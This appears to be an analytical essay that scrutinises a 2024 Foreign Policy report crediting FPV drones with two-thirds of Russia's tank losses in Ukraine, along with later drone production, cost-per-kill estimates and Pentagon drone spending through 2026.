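On April 9, 2024, Detsch reported that first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, accounted for more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks that Ukraine had destroyed "in recent months". Foreign Policy's *Ukraine’s Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia’s Tanks* (2024) attributed the figure to a NATO official, who spoke anonymously under the alliance's rules. Readers need to know who counted the tanks and how, even though a figure like this looks firmer than an official's account of who ordered the 2025 munitions halt.

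Washington was holding up aid at the time, and Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Detsch presented the drones largely as a stopgap.

### How an FPV drone attacks a tank

The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera, usually through goggles, and steers by radio. Often another drone, flying higher, has already found the tank. The FPV drone carries an explosive charge, in many cases 10 pounds or more, and the pilot crashes the drone into the target.

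Tanks have their thickest armor at the front, but a drone can fly around it and strike the roof, the rear, the engine compartment or an open hatch. One hit rarely destroys a tank. The first drone may only break a track or damage the engine, stranding the tank while operators send more drones to set off the ammunition inside. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who had last visited Ukrainian troops the previous November, told Detsch that destroying one could take 10 or more drones. He put the overall accuracy of FPV drones below 50%.

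Many drone attacks fail because cheap cameras work poorly at night or under cloud, or because homemade bombs explode in midair or not at all. Detsch described a video of an unexploded drone stuck in the front window of a Russian minivan. Russian crews also fit their tanks with jammers, which drown out the pilot's radio signal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) concluded in February of that year that electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was the most effective way to stop drones.

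### The two-thirds figure

Detsch's article doesn't say whether NATO counted the tanks itself or passed on a Ukrainian count. Ukrainian units know their own attacks best, but they have a reason to claim kills, since a successful unit can expect more drones and recruits. NATO could have checked the claims against satellite images or intercepted messages, but the article doesn't indicate that it did. Euromaidan Press' *FPV drones responsible for destroying more than two-thirds of Russian tanks* (2024) repeated the figure and credited Foreign Policy, so it doesn't count as a second source.

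The two-thirds figure is at least plausible, because Ukraine had enough drones. Euromaidan Press put production at about 50,000 FPV drones a month. At Lee's rate of 10 drones per tank, that many could destroy 5,000 tanks a month. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, later claimed nearly 10,000 tanks destroyed in the whole war. Ukraine could have used most of its drones on other targets, or lost them to jamming, and still have made two-thirds of its tank kills with the rest.

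A bigger problem is that the article doesn't say when "recent months" began or how many tanks were destroyed. If drones and all other weapons each destroyed 40 tanks a month, and a shell shortage then cut the other weapons' total to 20, the drones' share would rise from half to two-thirds without drones destroying any more tanks. These numbers are invented, but Ukraine was short of shells, so the official's figure can't show how much of the change came from better drones and how much from reduced artillery fire. Detsch did give readers the context to suspect this by mentioning the wait for ammunition in the same sentence as the figure.

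The same caution applies to later figures, because drones' share of tank kills means less when few tanks are moving. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, reported that both armies had come to rely less on artillery and to use fewer armored vehicles.

It is also unclear what counts as a drone kill. A mine might break a tank's track, the crew might run, and a drone might burn the empty tank an hour later. Detsch noted that some drones hit tanks already abandoned by their crews. In an account published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and policy, an analyst attributed many vehicle losses to a combination of remotely laid mines, FPV drones and larger drones that drop bombs at night. Javelins, which are shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles, also played a big part in the fighting around Kursk in Russia. Trench Art's *Small Drones, Big Impact* likewise credits a combination of drones,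 mines and artillery.

Video probably makes drones look more effective than they are. FPV drones film their own attacks and mines don't, so anyone who counts kills from footage will tend to credit the drones. Units also choose which clips to post. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organization CNA who studies the Russian military, told Detsch that the visible attacks were probably "a fraction of what's actually happening". The unseen attacks could include successes as well as failures.

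Foreign Policy wrote that Ukraine had "taken out" the tanks "using" FPV drones, which could mean that a drone destroyed a tank by itself or that it finished off a wreck. The figure is easier to believe if it means drones helped to destroy two-thirds of the tanks. The claim that drones destroyed that many alone would need evidence that the official did not give, at least in print.

The same official told Detsch that Ukraine hit about 80% of Iranian-made Shahed attack drones with machine guns and other small-caliber weapons. That could mean 80% of all the Shaheds Russia launched or only of those that flew within range of a gun, which would be much less impressive. Detsch cautioned that the guns were not a complete fix, since Ukraine was still asking for Patriot air-defense systems.

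### Artillery and the price of a kill

Detsch gave much space to people who thought drones could not do artillery's job. One Ukrainian official told him, "You cannot replace a 155 [mm] shell." Guns can sustain a higher rate of fire, and their shells make a bigger explosion. Jammers don't affect ordinary shells in flight, and Bendett said FPV drones normally have a range of only about 10 kilometers.

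The argument about range has held up least well. OSW (2025), the Warsaw research center, described a Ukrainian plan to use drones to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometers deep. By May 2026, according to Meduza (2026), FPV drones had driven back artillery and other heavy equipment and made mechanized assaults nearly impossible. Both sides had pulled back to a zone 20 to 50 kilometers behind the line of contact. The KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research group, estimated that drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets. Engaging a target doesn't always mean destroying it, but drones have clearly taken over more of artillery's work than the people Detsch interviewed expected. Still, neither side has won the war with drones, and Meduza's analysts warned against confusing a tactical advantage with a strategic breakthrough.

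The other objection was about price. Detsch reported that the drones cost $400 each, compared with $20 million for an American Predator. According to The Economist's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024), Jack Watling and his colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, doubted that effective drones could stay so cheap. Using Ukrainian military data, they argued that to have a good chance of destroying an armored vehicle, an FPV drone needs an infrared sensor for night missions, a radio that resists interference, a fairly large antenna and enough thrust to carry 5 kilograms of explosive.

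Trench Art cites the reporter David Hambling, who calculated from one Ukrainian drone unit's official figures for March 2025 that the unit needed about seven sorties to destroy a target. At $400 a drone, that comes to about $2,800 per target. Destroying a tank would cost more, because the unit's targets were not all tanks and this figure excludes the pilots and the drones that find the targets. Lee's estimate would put the cost at $4,000 or more. But even if a reliable drone cost 10 times as much, destroying a tank would cost about $40,000, and a tank costs millions. Watling's point is therefore a stronger argument against using FPV drones on everything than against using them on tanks.

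Bendett thought the drones had already changed how armies move. He told Detsch that it was "possible" for a drone to spot and ultimately hit any vehicle, system or soldier that moved on the battlefield. A week earlier, in *The Russians Sent A Platoon Of Grenade-Hurling Robotic Mini-Tanks Into Battle* (Axe, 2024), he had made the stronger claim that anything that moved "is seen and hit with a drone". The version in Detsch's article is easier to defend, given Lee's estimate that most drones miss.

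Gen. Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, said the Army could not buy a drone and expect to keep it "for the next 20 years" because the technology was changing too fast. His remark is good evidence of what he thought, but not of how many tanks the drones had destroyed. Fortune (2026) reported that George kept pressing to get drones to ordinary soldiers until Hegseth ousted him without explanation in April 2026.

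Detsch wrote that cheap drones had revolutionized the battlefield "for now" and compared them to the homemade bombs of the Iraq War. The hedge was sensible because tanks, according to The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare*, have survived anti-tank guns, guided missiles and attack helicopters, all of which caused periodic panic about their future. A Ukrainian tank crewman interviewed by the freelance journalist Kirichenko expected tanks to remain in use but thought FPV drones had permanently changed tank warfare.

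### Production and spending since 2024

Ukraine now makes far more drones, but sources disagree on some of the figures. UNITED24 Media put output for 2024 at 1.4 million drones of all types. It also reported production of about 200,000 FPV drones a month, 10 times as many as in early 2024. That implies a starting point of about 20,000 a month, whereas Euromaidan Press gave 50,000. By November 2025, the KSE Institute put Ukraine's capacity at 10 million drones a year. Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts, so it can be well above actual output. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, reported in 2026 that Ukraine was using 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year.

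The Pentagon has moved toward George's view of drones, at least on paper. In July 2025, Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as "consumable" because they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. That December, the department offered industry $1 billion over two years for more than 300,000 attack drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). That is up to $3,300 each, about eight times the price in Detsch's story. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported. But SOFX (2026), a special operations news site, noted that $53.6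 billion of the drone request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without the usual 60 votes. In October, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation, Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). After the Democrats' midterm victory, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged such a bill unlikely, so the Pentagon may get only a small part of the money.

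### His other reporting on drones and air defense

Detsch has continued to cover drones at Politico, but fewer of these stories can be traced to him. In September 2025 he spoke on KOA radio about the Russian drones that had entered Polish airspace (*POLITICO reporter Jack Detsch discusses Russian drones in Poland's airspace*, 2025). None of his known stories are about the Pentagon's use of AI, though the available record of his Politico work is incomplete.

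In March 2026, Detsch, Paul McLeary and Chris Lunday reported in "Ukraine's US air defenses are at risk in Iran war" that the war with Iran threatened Ukraine's supply of American air-defense weapons. The Pentagon's reviewers had worried about the same kind of shortage in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the story, Iran had launched more than 1,475 drones and over 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf. US and allied forces had intercepted more than 1,600 of these projectiles, largely with Patriot missiles at roughly $3 million each. A Patriot costs about 60 times as much as a Shahed drone, which costs around $50,000.

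Small Wars Journal also put the number of Patriots fired at hundreds, "possibly up to 1,000". Even if all 1,000 missiles hit, Patriots would account for only about 60% of the interceptions, and crews often fire two missiles at a single target. Cheaper weapons probably stopped many of the drones, which would make the 60-to-1 comparison a poor guide to the cost of the whole defense. For Ukraine, the number of Patriots left matters more than the cost, and the estimate of how many the US and its partners had fired was too vague to show how many remained.
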